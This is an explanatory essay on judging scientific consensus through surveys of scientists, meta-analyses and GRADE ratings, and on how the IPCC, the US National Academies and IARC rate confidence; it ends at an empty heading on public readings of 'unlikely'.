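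Percentages do help readers interpret petitions. The Discovery Institute, which opposes the theory of evolution, has collected more than 1,000 signatures from "scientists" who dissent from it, including surgeons and civil engineers. The team estimates that the world has at least 10 million scientists by that broad definition, so 1,000 dissenters are compatible with 99.99 per cent agreement. A petition can't establish the actual percentage, because many dissenters may never have seen it, but it does provide a minimum number of dissenters.

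### The scientists who did not reply

The team reports a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points either way for its figure of 93.2 per cent. That margin accounts for chance variation in a sample, but not for the possibility that the 13,278 scientists who didn't answer think differently from those who did.

Let r be the response rate and p the share of respondents who agree. The share of everyone invited who agree is r × p if none of the people who didn't respond agree, and r × p + (1 − r) if all of them do. In this survey r is 0.339 and p is 0.932, so the true share is between 31.6 and 97.7 per cent.

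The lower limit would be right only if none of the scientists who didn't reply would have agreed, which is hard to believe. People ignore unexpected emails for more ordinary reasons. Health scientists had the lowest response rate, at 28 per cent, which the team attributes to clinical work and too many surveys.

The late replies give a better idea of what the scientists who didn't respond might think. Agreement was 95.2 per cent after the first 4,505 responses, about halfway through the survey, and 93.2 per cent at the end, so about 89 per cent of the 2,302 scientists who answered in the second half, after a reminder email, must have agreed. Survey researchers often treat people who need a reminder as the closest available stand-ins for those who never answer. If 89 per cent of the scientists who didn't respond also agreed, the share among everyone invited would be about 91 per cent. If only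 80 per cent of them agreed, the share would still be about 85 per cent.

To find out whether the scientists who did not reply hold different views, the team could choose a few hundred of them at random and keep phoning until nearly all had answered. It could also check whether agreement falls as the response rate rises, since four institutions had response rates above 55 per cent. A clear fall would suggest that the scientists who did not reply are more doubtful than those who did.

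A response rate of a third is high for this kind of survey. The leading survey of climate opinion reached 25 per cent. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's 2024 survey of experts on where COVID-19 came from got 168 replies, or 14.8 per cent. The other 85 per cent might all hold a given view or all reject it, so the share of everyone invited who holds it could be anywhere in a range of 85 points. It is also harder to assume that the experts who didn't reply have similar views to those who did, because the question is politically charged and an expert might have good reason to stay out of it. The survey is worth citing as the opinion of the 168 people who answered. Nearly all scientists accept that a virus causes COVID-19, but that agreement doesn't extend to the virus's origin.

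### Panels that publish names and confidence

The Clark Center at the University of Chicago's business school regularly asks fixed panels of prominent economists whether they agree with statements about the economy. It publishes each member's answer by name, along with their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. Readers can see who did not answer, and whether the people who agree are sure or only somewhat confident.

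The Durham survey can't show this, because "agree" might mean that a scientist thinks a claim is 60 per cent likely or 99 per cent likely. The difference matters little for the cause of COVID-19 but a great deal for its origin. But the Clark Center chooses its panellists, each panel has only a few dozen members, and an economist who answers by name may hesitate to say something unpopular. Anonymous surveys are better for finding out whether many scientists privately disagree, and named panels are better for finding out what particular experts think and how sure they are.

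### Polling astrobiologists about alien life

The Durham network now calls itself C-SCOPE, the Centre for Scientific Community Opinion Polling and Evaluation, and more than 80 institutions have provisionally agreed to take part. Its published surveys since 2023 have mostly been about alien life.

In 2024 a Durham University team asked astrobiologists, who study the possibility of life beyond Earth, whether such life probably exists somewhere in the universe. *Do aliens exist?* reports that 86.6 per cent of 521 respondents agreed, 12 per cent were neutral and under 2 per cent disagreed. Leaving out the neutral votes would raise agreement to about 98 per cent, but this would not mean the same as 98 per cent agreement on global warming, because nobody has observed alien life. The survey measures how plausible astrobiologists find it, and people who find it implausible may be less likely to enter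 the field. The team also polled 534 scientists from other fields for comparison.

In April 2025 astronomers announced possible signs of life on K2-18b, a planet outside the solar system, and some headlines called it the strongest evidence so far. Eight days later, C-SCOPE sent out a survey about the claim. Of 496 astrobiologists, 6.6 per cent agreed that "scientists have probably found extraterrestrial life on exoplanet K2-18b". The figure for a similar question about evidence of ancient life on Mars was 15.1 per cent. A person or language model that judged expert opinion by the headlines would have been badly misled. No assessment body could have produced a report in eight days, so a survey was the only realistic way to measure opinion that quickly. But the paper reporting the results did not come out until June 2026, more than a year after the announcement.

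### Which claims have a survey

Surveys work best for a claim that fits into one sentence, means the same to everyone who reads it, and falls within the expertise of a group that surveyors can identify and email. They also work for claims so basic that no paper states them. They are much less useful for estimating the size of an effect, or for questions whose answer depends on the dose, the patient or the place.

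Narrow specialisms are difficult to poll anonymously. If all the chemists at a small university vote the same way, anyone who sees the results knows how each of them voted. To avoid this, the COVID-19 survey left out any field with fewer than ten scientists at an institution. Narrower categories would make the problem worse, but on a technical question the few specialists may be the only people worth asking.

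Scientists have never been surveyed on most claims. Vickers (2026) writes in *Could it be aliens?* that when a scientific controversy is in the news, we usually don't know what the majority of scientists think. He hopes to poll scientists in as little as two days on claims such as whether taking Tylenol during pregnancy causes autism, and C-SCOPE also plans to ask about climate change. For now, if a user asks what percentage of scientists accept a claim, the accurate answer will usually be that nobody has measured it.

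## What does a meta-analysis establish?

Where no survey of scientists' views exists, an assistant can often find a meta-analysis, especially in medicine, psychology and education. A good meta-analysis is often the best available evidence of what informed scientists ought to think, but its pooled results can't show whether scientists agree.

A meta-analysis is normally the last step of a systematic review, which searches for all the studies on a question by a method fixed in advance and rates their quality. If the review is careless, correct arithmetic won't make the result reliable. Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews in medicine, has a handbook on how to do them. Its chapter on meta-analysis, *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), opens with a section headed "Do not start here!"

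### The steps before pooling

Reviewers start by defining the question. Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues (2025) recommend stating the population, intervention, comparison and outcome. For example, do people on flights longer than six hours get fewer blood clots if they wear compression stockings than if they don't?

A meta-analysis's finding about one outcome is easy to misquote as a finding about another. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, summarise a review of nine trials of compression stockings on long flights. In low-risk passengers, stockings cut the risk of clots without symptoms from about 10 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. But none of the 2,821 participants died or had a clot with symptoms, so the trials can't show directly whether stockings prevent either. An assistant would therefore go beyond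 the review if it said "trials show stockings prevent deaths on long flights".

The next step is the search. Nordmann, Kasenda and Briel (2012) say in *Meta-analyses* that it should be comprehensive and reproducible. A narrow search, such as one limited to English, can miss most of the evidence. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Core GRADE 4* that in a review of one class of drugs for chronic hives, 24 of the 34 relevant trials were in Chinese.

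The reviewers then decide which studies to include, ideally by rules they wrote before they knew the results, and judge each study's risk of bias. A randomised trial assigns treatments by chance, so the groups should start out alike. Reviewers check whether staff could foresee the assignments, whether patients and doctors knew who was getting which treatment, and how many patients dropped out. Setting aside the trials at high risk of bias can change the result a great deal. Guyatt and colleagues describe a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia in which six such trials found that the drugs shortened hospital stays by 4.4 days. The reviewers relied instead on three better trials, which had more than three times as many patients and found a reduction of 1.0 day.

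### Pooling five invented trials

The simplest way to pool is a weighted average that gives precise studies more weight. If study i found an effect Yᵢ with standard error SEᵢ (roughly, how far chance alone would typically move the result), the average is

M = Σ(Yᵢ / SEᵢ²) / Σ(1 / SEᵢ²)

Under the inverse-variance method, a trial with a standard error of 1 counts four times as much as a trial with a standard error of 2.

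Suppose five trials find that a drug lowers blood pressure by 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 mmHg more than a placebo, each with a standard error of 1. The trials get equal weight, so the average is 5. If the drug's true effect is the same in every trial, the standard error of that average is 1/√5, or 0.45, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 4.1 to 5.9.

But these results are too far apart for chance to explain. Chance alone would give them a variance of about 1, and their actual variance is 10. The random-effects model allows for this by letting the true effect differ from study to study. In Cochrane's notation,

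yᵢ = μ + uᵢ + εᵢ

where μ is the average true effect, uᵢ is the amount by which study i's true effect differs from it, and εᵢ is chance error. The variance of the uᵢ is τ². In this example τ² is 10 − 1 = 9, so true effects have a standard deviation of 3 mmHg. Each study's weight becomes 1/(SEᵢ² + τ²), or 1/10, and the standard error of the average rises to √(10/5), or 1.41.

I² gives the share of the variation that comes from real differences between studies:

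I² = τ² / (τ² + SE²) = 9 / 10 = 90%

Deeks and colleagues call an I² above about 75 per cent considerable, though they warn against strict thresholds. I² is a proportion, so it doesn't measure how many mmHg the effects differ by. If the trials were smaller, each with a standard error of 3, the same differences between true effects would give an I² of only 50 per cent.

The prediction interval does give the spread in mmHg. It is the range in which the true effect in a new, similar study would probably fall:

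M ± t × √(τ² + SE(M)²)

For five studies the multiplier t is 2.776, so the interval is 5 ± 2.776 × √(9 + 2).

| What the interval describes | 95% interval (mmHg) |
|---|---|
| The effect, if it is the same everywhere | 4.1 to 5.9 |
| The average effect, if effects differ (same multiplier) | 1.1 to 8.9 |
| The effect in a new, similar setting | −4.2 to 14.2 |

The drug clearly works on average, and all five trials favoured it, but the prediction interval includes zero. On the same assumptions, the drug would probably still lower blood pressure in a new setting, with about a 10 per cent chance that it does nothing or raises it. Much of the interval's width comes from having only five trials, which is about the fewest for which Deeks and colleagues encourage a prediction interval. An assistant could fairly say that the drug lowers blood pressure by about 5 mmHg on average, that the effect varies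 a lot, and that nobody yet knows for whom it works best.

Published reviews often don't account for differences in effect between studies. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* looked at 31 Cochrane reviews that had assumed a single common effect. In 26 of them, the differences between studies were potentially moderate or large, so the confidence intervals in those reviews were probably too narrow.

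### What "low certainty" means

Many reviewers in medicine rate the certainty of evidence with a system called GRADE, which more than 100 organisations have adopted. They give each outcome its own rating of high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high. Other studies usually start at low, because people who choose a treatment may differ from people who don't. Reviewers can then lower the rating, usually by one level per problem, for five reasons:

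- The studies have a high risk of bias.
- Their results differ and nobody can explain why.
- They tested different patients, treatments or outcomes from the ones in the question.
- The estimate is imprecise.
- Studies with disappointing results are probably missing.

Reviewers can also raise the rating, mostly for non-randomised studies, for three reasons. The first is a large effect. Guyatt and colleagues suggest considering one level up if a treatment or exposure more than doubles or halves a risk, and two levels if it changes the risk more than fivefold. Babies who sleep on their fronts have about 4.5 times the odds of sudden infant death, which would justify one level. The second is that larger doses have larger effects, although this can mislead. Several studies found more pancreatic cancer in people who drank more coffee, but those people also smoked more, and smoking was the cause.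 The third is that any remaining bias would have hidden the effect rather than created it.

*Navigation Support during Transitions in Care for Persons with Complex Care Needs* reprints the GRADE Working Group's definition of low certainty: "the true effect may be substantially different from the estimate". The true effect could be larger or smaller. In the stockings review, six trials found that stockings reduced swelling by 4.7 points on a ten-point scale. The evidence was of low certainty because nobody had validated the scale and the people measuring the swelling knew who had worn stockings. It would be a mistake to conclude from this low certainty that stockings probably don't reduce swelling.

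Experts may also agree when the evidence has a low rating. They may all think the studies are weak, or be sure of something that nobody has formally studied. Guyatt and colleagues point out that patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, did so badly before insulin and so much better with it that nobody thought a formal study worthwhile. An assistant that took the lack of trials as a lack of agreement would wrongly report that doctors doubt the treatment.

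A rating also depends on the claim being rated. In *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), raters first choose a target, such as whether the effect is above zero or large enough to matter to patients. In the blood pressure example, one can be surer that the average effect is above zero than that it is above 3 mmHg. GRADE's developers acknowledge that raters still have to use judgment. An FAQ on Clarity Research's *Core GRADE* site says ratings should reflect the "educated, thoughtful gestalts of the people making the ratings". Two competent teams can therefore rate the same evidence differently.

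### Missing studies and flexible analysis

Reviewers can pool only the results they can find. Of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency judged 38 positive, and companies published 37 of those. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. A reader of the journals would have seen 51 trials, 48 of them (94 per cent) apparently positive, whereas the FDA judged 51 per cent of the registered trials positive. For the antidepressant reboxetine, Guyatt and colleagues report that the published data overstated the benefit over placebo by up to 115 per cent.

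Agreement among published trials doesn't by itself show that a treatment works. To take an extreme case, if 200 teams each test a useless drug, about five will find a statistically significant benefit by chance. If only those five publish, a meta-analysis will show a clear effect and low I², because all five results had to reach the same significance threshold.

Reviewers look for missing studies with a funnel plot, which plots each study's result against its precision. Small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the average. If the small studies with poor results are absent, they may have gone unpublished, though small studies can also differ for other reasons. The method is unreliable with fewer than ten studies. The random-effects model can make the bias from missing studies worse, because it gives small studies more weight. With a between-study variance (τ²) of 9, a trial with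 a standard error of 1 counts only 1.8 times as much as a trial with a standard error of 3, instead of nine times.

Flexible analysis has a similar effect within a single study. A researcher who measures several outcomes, or analyses one in several ways, can report whichever result looks best, and the reviewers see only that result. If a treatment is useless, five independent analyses have a 23 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

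### The ivermectin trials

In early 2021 the researcher Andrew Hill presented a meta-analysis of trials of ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, for COVID-19. It found a risk ratio for death of 0.17, meaning that patients on ivermectin died at 17 per cent of the rate of the other patients. The published version, which included more studies, found a 56 per cent reduction in deaths. Paul Sax, who edited the journal that published it, recalls in NEJM's *The Rise and Fall of Ivermectin* (2022) that the researchers behind the largest trial had repeatedly assured Hill that their data were sound.

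The blog post *Ivermectin*, from Astral Codex Ten, reports that outsiders got into the password-protected raw data of an influential Egyptian trial of ivermectin. Some patients appeared to have died before the trial began, and others came in blocks of four that looked copied and pasted. Hill offered to retract his paper and published a new analysis, *Ivermectin for COVID-19* (2022), that separated the trials by quality. The risk ratio for death was 0.08 in the suspect trial and 0.96 in the trials at low risk of bias, with a confidence interval from 0.56 to 1.66. That interval is too wide to prove ivermectin useless, but the analysis no longer provided evidence that it saved lives. A later review of phase III trials, *Efficacy of Ivermectin, Chloroquine/Hydroxychloroquine, and Azithromycin in Managing COVID-19*, reports that most studies found no significant benefit.

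*Ivermectin under scrutiny* pooled ten trials with 3,472 patients and found that the odds of death were about half as high with ivermectin. The benefit came from the trials at high risk of bias. In the others, the odds were only about 11 per cent lower, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. A reader could not have seen this from the usual statistics, because I², which measures how much results vary between trials beyond chance, was only 29 per cent.

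Reviewers rate quality mostly from a paper's description of its methods, and a fraudulent paper can describe excellent ones. Paul Garner, a Cochrane editor, told Cosmos that "everything is based on trust in science". Five researchers who investigate suspicious papers, including Jack Lawrence and Kyle Sheldrick, argued in *Nature Medicine* that reviewers should instead examine every patient's anonymised records. According to Medical Xpress (2021), they would exclude any trial whose records are not shared. They acknowledged, in a passage reprinted by Medical Brief, that this would change a nearly universal practice. A published reply, *Meta-analyses based on summary data can provide timely, thorough and reliable evidence* (2022), defends the existing method. The strict rule would catch more fraud, but it would also exclude honest trials whose records were never shared, and in a pandemic the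 delay could lead to deaths.

Duplicate data can distort a meta-analysis even without fraud. If the same patients appear in two papers and the reviewers don't notice, those patients get counted twice. In the blood pressure example, double-counting the trial that found 9 mmHg would raise the average from 5 to 5.7.

### Meta-analyses against large replications

Psychologists have tested how much these problems matter. In some projects, many laboratories repeat the same experiment, with a large combined sample and a plan they register in advance. They publish the result whatever it is, so selective publication can't inflate it. In *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects* (2020), Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson found 15 meta-analyses of effects that such projects had also tested. The two estimates differed significantly in 12 of the 15 cases. On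 average, the meta-analysis gave an effect almost three times as large. Three statistical corrections for bias didn't substantially improve the match.

Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data and concluded, in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, that the gap is still unexplained. Publication bias is an obvious possible cause, but the gap could also arise because a replication project usually tests one version of an experiment, while a meta-analysis pools many, and some versions may produce a stronger effect. Fifteen pairs are too few to justify dividing every effect in psychology by three. Still, if an assistant finds both kinds of evidence for the same effect, it should give more weight to the replication, at least for the version of the experiment that the laboratories ran.

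### Is meta-analysis too malleable?

Stegenga (2011) argues in *Is Meta-Analysis the Platinum Standard of Evidence?* that meta-analysis doesn't deserve its high rank. Researchers often place it above randomised trials, which they call the gold standard of evidence. Reviewers have to decide which studies to include, how to judge their quality and how to combine them. Each decision involves personal judgment, so two teams can start with the same evidence and reach contradictory conclusions. Stegenga prefers an older approach, associated with the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill, that weighs many different kinds of evidence.

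For example, OrthoEvidence's *Meta-analyses Are Only As Good As The Studies They Combine* compares two meta-analyses of ivermectin that came out at about the same time. One included 15 trials and found that the drug reduced deaths, while the other included two and found no clear effect.

Defenders reply that reviewers can limit this freedom by registering their rules in advance, and can correct for missing studies. Lakens, Hilgard and Staaks (2016), in *On the reproducibility of meta-analyses*, want reviewers to make their work reproducible so that others can see how much each choice matters. Maassen, van Assen and colleagues (2020), in *Reproducibility of individual effect sizes in meta-analyses in psychology*, tried to recompute 500 individual results from 33 meta-analyses and could not reproduce 224 of them, mostly because the papers left out how the reviewers had chosen or calculated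 them. The pooled results changed little, with slight discrepancies in 13 of the 33 meta-analyses. *In defense of meta-analysis* adds that critics overlook the full range of methods, and that many of the problems they identify are not unique to meta-analysis.

Registering a meta-analysis helps less than registering a new experiment because, as Deeks and colleagues admit, reviewers often know some of the results when they write their rules. The replications in psychology also give little reason to trust bias correction. So Stegenga is right that a meta-analysis should not settle a dispute just because it is a meta-analysis. But his alternative involves at least as much judgment, and it is harder for an outsider to see where that judgment was used. If a meta-analysis lists its trials and their results, an AI can pool them again under different rules and check whether the conclusion still holds.

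### Checks on a meta-analysis

An assistant can make most of these checks from the paper itself:

1. Find the date of the search, which may be long before the date of publication. Any trial that came out after the search is missing.
2. Look at the number of studies and their size. Guyatt and colleagues describe a review of flavonoids for haemorrhoids that found large benefits in 11 trials. The largest had 234 participants, and industry had sponsored all of them, which is reason enough to suspect that others went unpublished.
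3. Look for the prediction interval. If the paper doesn't give one, the assistant can calculate it from τ² and the standard error of the average, or from the individual results. It can also leave out each trial in turn. In *Ivermectin under scrutiny*, dropping a single trial substantially changed the estimate for deaths.
4. Read the certainty rating for the outcome the user asked about, along with the reasons for it.
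5. Search for retractions of the meta-analysis and of every trial in it.

The last check needs sources outside the paper, and reviewers sometimes miss it. A preprint server withdrew the Egyptian ivermectin trial on 14 July 2021. In August, Cruciani and colleagues submitted a meta-analysis that still included the trial, and they explained in a *Correction* that they hadn't known about the withdrawal. But they had already rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low because most of the trials were at risk of bias, so a reader who read the rating along with the estimate had good reason to doubt the result.

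## How do bodies such as the IPCC and national academies rate their confidence?

Evidence on how humans are changing the climate comes from ice cores, satellite records, physical theory and computer models. A meta-analysis can pool several trials of one drug, but no formula can combine such different kinds of evidence into a single estimate. For questions like this, governments ask a panel of experts to review the research and agree on what it supports. Many panels also rate how sure they are of each finding, which is what a user wants to know when asking whether something is settled. The ratings are easy to misread because organisations give ordinary words such as "likely" and "probably" special meanings, which differ from one organisation to another.

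### How the IPCC writes a report

An IPCC report takes three or four years. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a workshop briefing that the panel has not formally endorsed, divides the work into ten steps. Governments agree on an outline, and then they and observer organisations nominate authors, usually five or six nominees for each place. The elected scientists who lead the IPCC's working groups choose among them. Under the IPCC's procedures (2013), they should aim for a range of scientific views and countries, a balance of men and women, and a mix of new and experienced authors. They appointed 664 authors for the Seventh Assessment, which is now under way.

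Each chapter has 10 to 20 authors, who assess published research rather than doing their own. Nearly everything they cite is in English, so they may miss findings published only in Chinese or Spanish journals.

Outside experts comment on the first formal draft. For the next volume on climate science, the IPCC (2026) scheduled this review for 10 August to 2 October 2026. Experts and governments then comment on a second draft. The authors must answer every comment, either accepting it or explaining why not, and review editors check that they do. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency* puts the total for the Sixth Assessment at almost 200,000 comments. The IPCC publishes the comments and replies, so an AI can look up whether a reviewer objected to a finding and how the authors responded.

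Each volume of the Sixth Assessment ran to between 2,000 and 3,000 pages. A technical summary condenses the chapters, and a summary for policymakers is much shorter still. According to a fact sheet from the IPCC (2021), governments "approve" the summary for policymakers line by line, with the authors in the room. They only "accept" the chapters and the technical summary, meaning that they consider these texts comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not negotiated the sentences. If the approval session changes the summary for policymakers, the authors may then adjust the chapters slightly to match, which the IPCC calls "trickle-back".

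*Governmental Approval* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) explains that this process gives governments a sense of ownership of the result. A government that has agreed to every sentence will find it harder to disown the report.

### Confidence and likelihood

The IPCC's rules for rating findings date from 2010, when an independent review had just recommended changes. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales.

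The first is confidence, which expresses how sure the authors are that a finding is valid. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also rate the agreement as low, medium or high, based on how far the published research points the same way rather than on a poll of scientists. They then combine the two ratings into a confidence level of very low, low, medium, high or very high. For some combinations, they may give only the two separate ratings.

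| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | Confidence or probability if possible | Confidence or probability if possible | Confidence or probability |
| **Medium agreement** | No specific rule | No specific rule | Confidence or probability if possible |
| **Low agreement** | Separate ratings only | No specific rule | Confidence or probability if possible |

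Confidence rises towards the top right of this grid, but the guidance does not fix a level for each square. Three studies that all agree and thirty good studies that conflict might both get medium confidence. In the first case scientists need more studies, and in the second they need to explain the conflict. Under the guidance, authors should record their reasoning in the chapter as a "traceable account".

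The second scale, likelihood, gives the probability of an outcome. Authors can base it on statistics, computer models or their own judgment.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
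| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so "likely" covers 66 to 100 per cent, not just 66 to 90. "About as likely as not" is an estimate of probability, so authors should not use it to mean that nobody knows.

Confidence levels don't correspond to percentages. High confidence can go with any probability. For example, one can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. If authors give a likelihood without a confidence level, the reader can assume their confidence is high or very high, because the guidance allows them to omit the level only when it is.

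The most certain findings may have no confidence rating. IPCC guidance lets authors state a finding as fact when the evidence is overwhelming. The IPCC's *Headline Statements from the Summary for Policymakers*, for example, calls human influence on warming "unequivocal" without adding a rating. An AI that searched a report for "very high confidence" would miss this finding.

The IPCC's likelihood and confidence scales are hard to compare. The McGuinness Institute (2021) quotes a sentence from the 2021 summary about the effects of each additional half degree of warming. In that sentence, more intense and frequent heat extremes are rated "very likely", while heavier rain, and drought in some regions, are given "high confidence". A reader can't tell from these labels which effect the authors are surer of. *Confident, likely, or both?* notes that the IPCC had not updated the system since 2010,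 despite complaints that authors applied it inconsistently. The 2026 workshop briefing still refers to the 2010 guidance.

### Reading a sentence about the ice sheets

The IPCC's 2021 summary, as Corrales Comment (2021) reprinted it, rates it "very likely" that human influence contributed to the surface melting of the Greenland Ice Sheet over the past two decades. The same sentence adds that "there is only limited evidence, with medium agreement," of human influence on Antarctica's loss of ice.

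The Greenland half gives a probability of at least 90 per cent. It states no confidence level, which implies at least high confidence. "Contributed" is weaker than "was the main cause", and "surface melting" excludes the ice that breaks off Greenland's glaciers into the sea.

For Antarctica, the sentence gives the two separate ratings and no confidence level. It treats the ice loss as fact, and it doesn't mean that humans probably had nothing to do with it. An assistant could put the whole sentence like this: "There is at least a 90 per cent chance that humans helped cause the recent surface melting in Greenland. Antarctica is losing ice too, but in 2021 there wasn't enough good evidence to say whether humans were responsible."

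### The US National Academies

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine advise the US government, usually when an agency or Congress asks them to. For a consensus study, the academies agree on the question with the sponsor and appoint a committee of unpaid experts. They publish the proposed members' names and invite public comment. Members must disclose their financial interests, and someone with a conflict of interest can serve only if the academies decide and publicly state that the conflict is unavoidable. The academies don't treat strong opinions as conflicts of interest, but they try to balance them within the committee.

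The committee can hear evidence in public but deliberates in private. Outside experts then review the draft, and the committee does not learn their names until the report comes out. The committee must respond to all the reviewers' comments before the academies will release the report.

The sponsor of a national academy study pays for it but can't edit the conclusions, whereas governments have to agree to every line of an IPCC summary. But the IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments and the academies generally don't, so outsiders learn less about what an academy's experts argued over. Committee members can publish a dissent, but a joint text may still hide disagreements they preferred to keep private, as the 1956 radiation report did.

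The academies have no single scale of confidence. Their 2017 report on cannabis sorted the evidence into conclusive, substantial, moderate, limited, and none or insufficient, and other committees have used other terms. An assistant that quotes "substantial evidence" from one of their reports should look up how that committee defined the term.

### What the cancer agency's groups measure

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, convenes experts to judge whether something can cause cancer. They consider studies of people, experiments on animals, and evidence about how the substance acts in the body. Historically they have used five groups:

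- Group 1, carcinogenic to humans, includes tobacco smoking and processed meat.
- Group 2A, probably carcinogenic, includes red meat.
- Group 2B, possibly carcinogenic, includes the sweetener aspartame.
- Group 3, not classifiable, includes coffee.
- Group 4, probably not carcinogenic, only ever contained one chemical, caprolactam. IARC abolished the group in 2019.

IARC's groups reflect the strength of the evidence, not the size of the risk. Smoking and processed meat are both in Group 1 because there is convincing evidence that each causes cancer. But smoking makes lung cancer at least fifteen times as likely, while IARC's experts estimated that eating 50 grams of processed meat a day raises the risk of bowel cancer by about 18 per cent. If 40 in 1,000 people would otherwise get bowel cancer, about 47 would get it if they all ate that much.

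IARC's "probably" and "possibly" have no percentages attached, unlike "likely" in an IPCC report. IARC also assesses whether something can cause cancer at all, not whether it does at the doses people normally encounter, so it can seem to contradict agencies that assess everyday exposure. An assistant that looked only at IARC's groups would be badly wrong about whether bacon is as dangerous as cigarettes.

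### Are the IPCC's ratings too cautious?

In 2013 Keynyn Brysse and colleagues argued that climate scientists err on the side of "least drama", understating risks because of professional norms and the fear of seeming alarmist. For example, the IPCC's 2007 report projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but left out any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets, which models could not yet represent well. The report disclosed this omission, but anyone who took 59 centimetres as the worst case was misled. The 2021 report's range reaches 101 centimetres by 2100, although the two ranges are not directly comparable.

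In *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019) counted 3,191 confidence and likelihood terms in the physical science volume of the IPCC's Fifth Assessment. In that volume's summary for policymakers, 59 per cent of the confidence ratings were medium or lower, and the average was slightly above medium. They call this tone "remarkably conservative", given how strongly scientists agree that humans are changing the climate.

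The count is useful, but it doesn't show that the ratings are too low. The average leaves out the surest findings, which are stated as plain fact without a rating. It also leaves out many high-confidence findings, because authors can omit the confidence level when they give a likelihood. On the other hand, the guidance tells authors to report low-confidence findings only on matters of major concern, which raises the average. The average also depends on which questions a report covers. A report with more findings about regional rainfall will have a lower average even if its authors are no more cautious.

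A better test would track rated findings over time. If nearly all the findings the IPCC had rated "likely" turned out to be true, it could have expressed more confidence, although the rating would still be technically correct because "likely" covers probabilities up to 100 per cent.

### Do the summaries exaggerate?

Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026), in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They used language models to score about 114,000 matched pairs of claims from all six IPCC assessments and ten American and British news outlets. They compared the technical summaries with the summaries for policymakers, and the summaries for policymakers with the news. At both steps the claims shifted towards the more severe end of the evidence but stayed within the IPCC's accepted ranges. The shift came mainly from emphasising the larger numbers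 in a range. Dropping words about uncertainty contributed less, and choosing the worst emissions scenarios contributed almost nothing.

*Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, by the political scientist Roger Pielke, reports that three language models scored each pair from −2 to +2. The average shift between the technical summary and the summary for policymakers was 4 to 13 per cent of the maximum. The largest shift, 13 per cent, is 0.26 points, equivalent to about a quarter of the claims moving one step towards the severe end and the rest not moving. All three models found a shift in the same direction, which is reassuring, but they may have made similar mistakes.

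The finding has some older support. In 2001 a committee of the National Research Council, part of the US academies, compared that year's IPCC science volume with its summary for policymakers. It found that the summary had less about the basis for uncertainty and more emphasis on areas of major concern. The US lead authors told the committee that most of the changes had no significant impact.

Brysse and colleagues are concerned with how scientists get from the evidence to a projection. Galiani and colleagues start from the technical summary, by which point the report's authors have already settled on a range. Because the two papers are mostly about different steps, the new results don't comprehensively refute Brysse and colleagues, although Pielke thinks they do. He also points out that Galiani and colleagues measured only two steps in a longer process.

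Suppose the evidence supports a sea-level rise of 30 to 120 centimetres, but cautious authors report 30 to 100. A summary that highlights "up to 100 centimetres" then emphasises the severe end of their range but still understates the worst case. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues can also be right, since a summary can highlight a high number and give it a modest confidence rating.

Some emphasis on the high end may also be deliberate. The 2010 guidance encourages authors to describe unlikely outcomes that would do great damage. An engineer planning a sea wall needs to know about them, but someone who asks how much the sea will probably rise also needs the middle of the range.

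### What governments change

In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) compared drafts and final versions of eight summaries from the Fourth and Fifth Assessments. Government review and approval lengthened every summary, by 17 to 53 per cent.

They also classified all 886 revisions to one summary, on the impacts of climate change. The scientists made 598 of these before the approval session, after reading the governments' written comments, mostly to make the text clearer, more rigorous or better explained. The other 288 came during the session, when policy relevance, fuller examples and changes of emphasis were more common reasons for revision.

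Three of the four researchers, Katharine Mach, Michael Mastrandrea and Christopher Field, had a stake in the answer because they had helped to write the 2010 guidance. According to Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, Field had also co-chaired the working group that produced that summary. The researchers' word counts are easy to check, but labelling the purpose of each change took more judgment.

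Strong political opposition doesn't necessarily weaken a finding. According to *Changing climate change*, references to cumulative carbon emissions were among the most controversial parts of the IPCC's 2013 summary, and China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed them. Mach and colleagues found that this material still grew from 145 to 275 words.

Where governments could not agree, however, the summaries lost material. The summary on cutting emissions lost three figures that showed emissions by region or income group, and its section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. An assistant therefore can't conclude that the scientists had nothing to say about a topic just because it is missing from a summary for policymakers.

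Governments can also affect how strong a claim sounds. *Prolepsis and Rendering Futures in Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Reports* recounts the climate scientist Michael Mann's story of the 1995 report. Delegates from major oil-exporting nations objected to calling the human influence on climate "appreciable", and after two days of argument the summary called it "discernible".

### How the public reads "unlikely"

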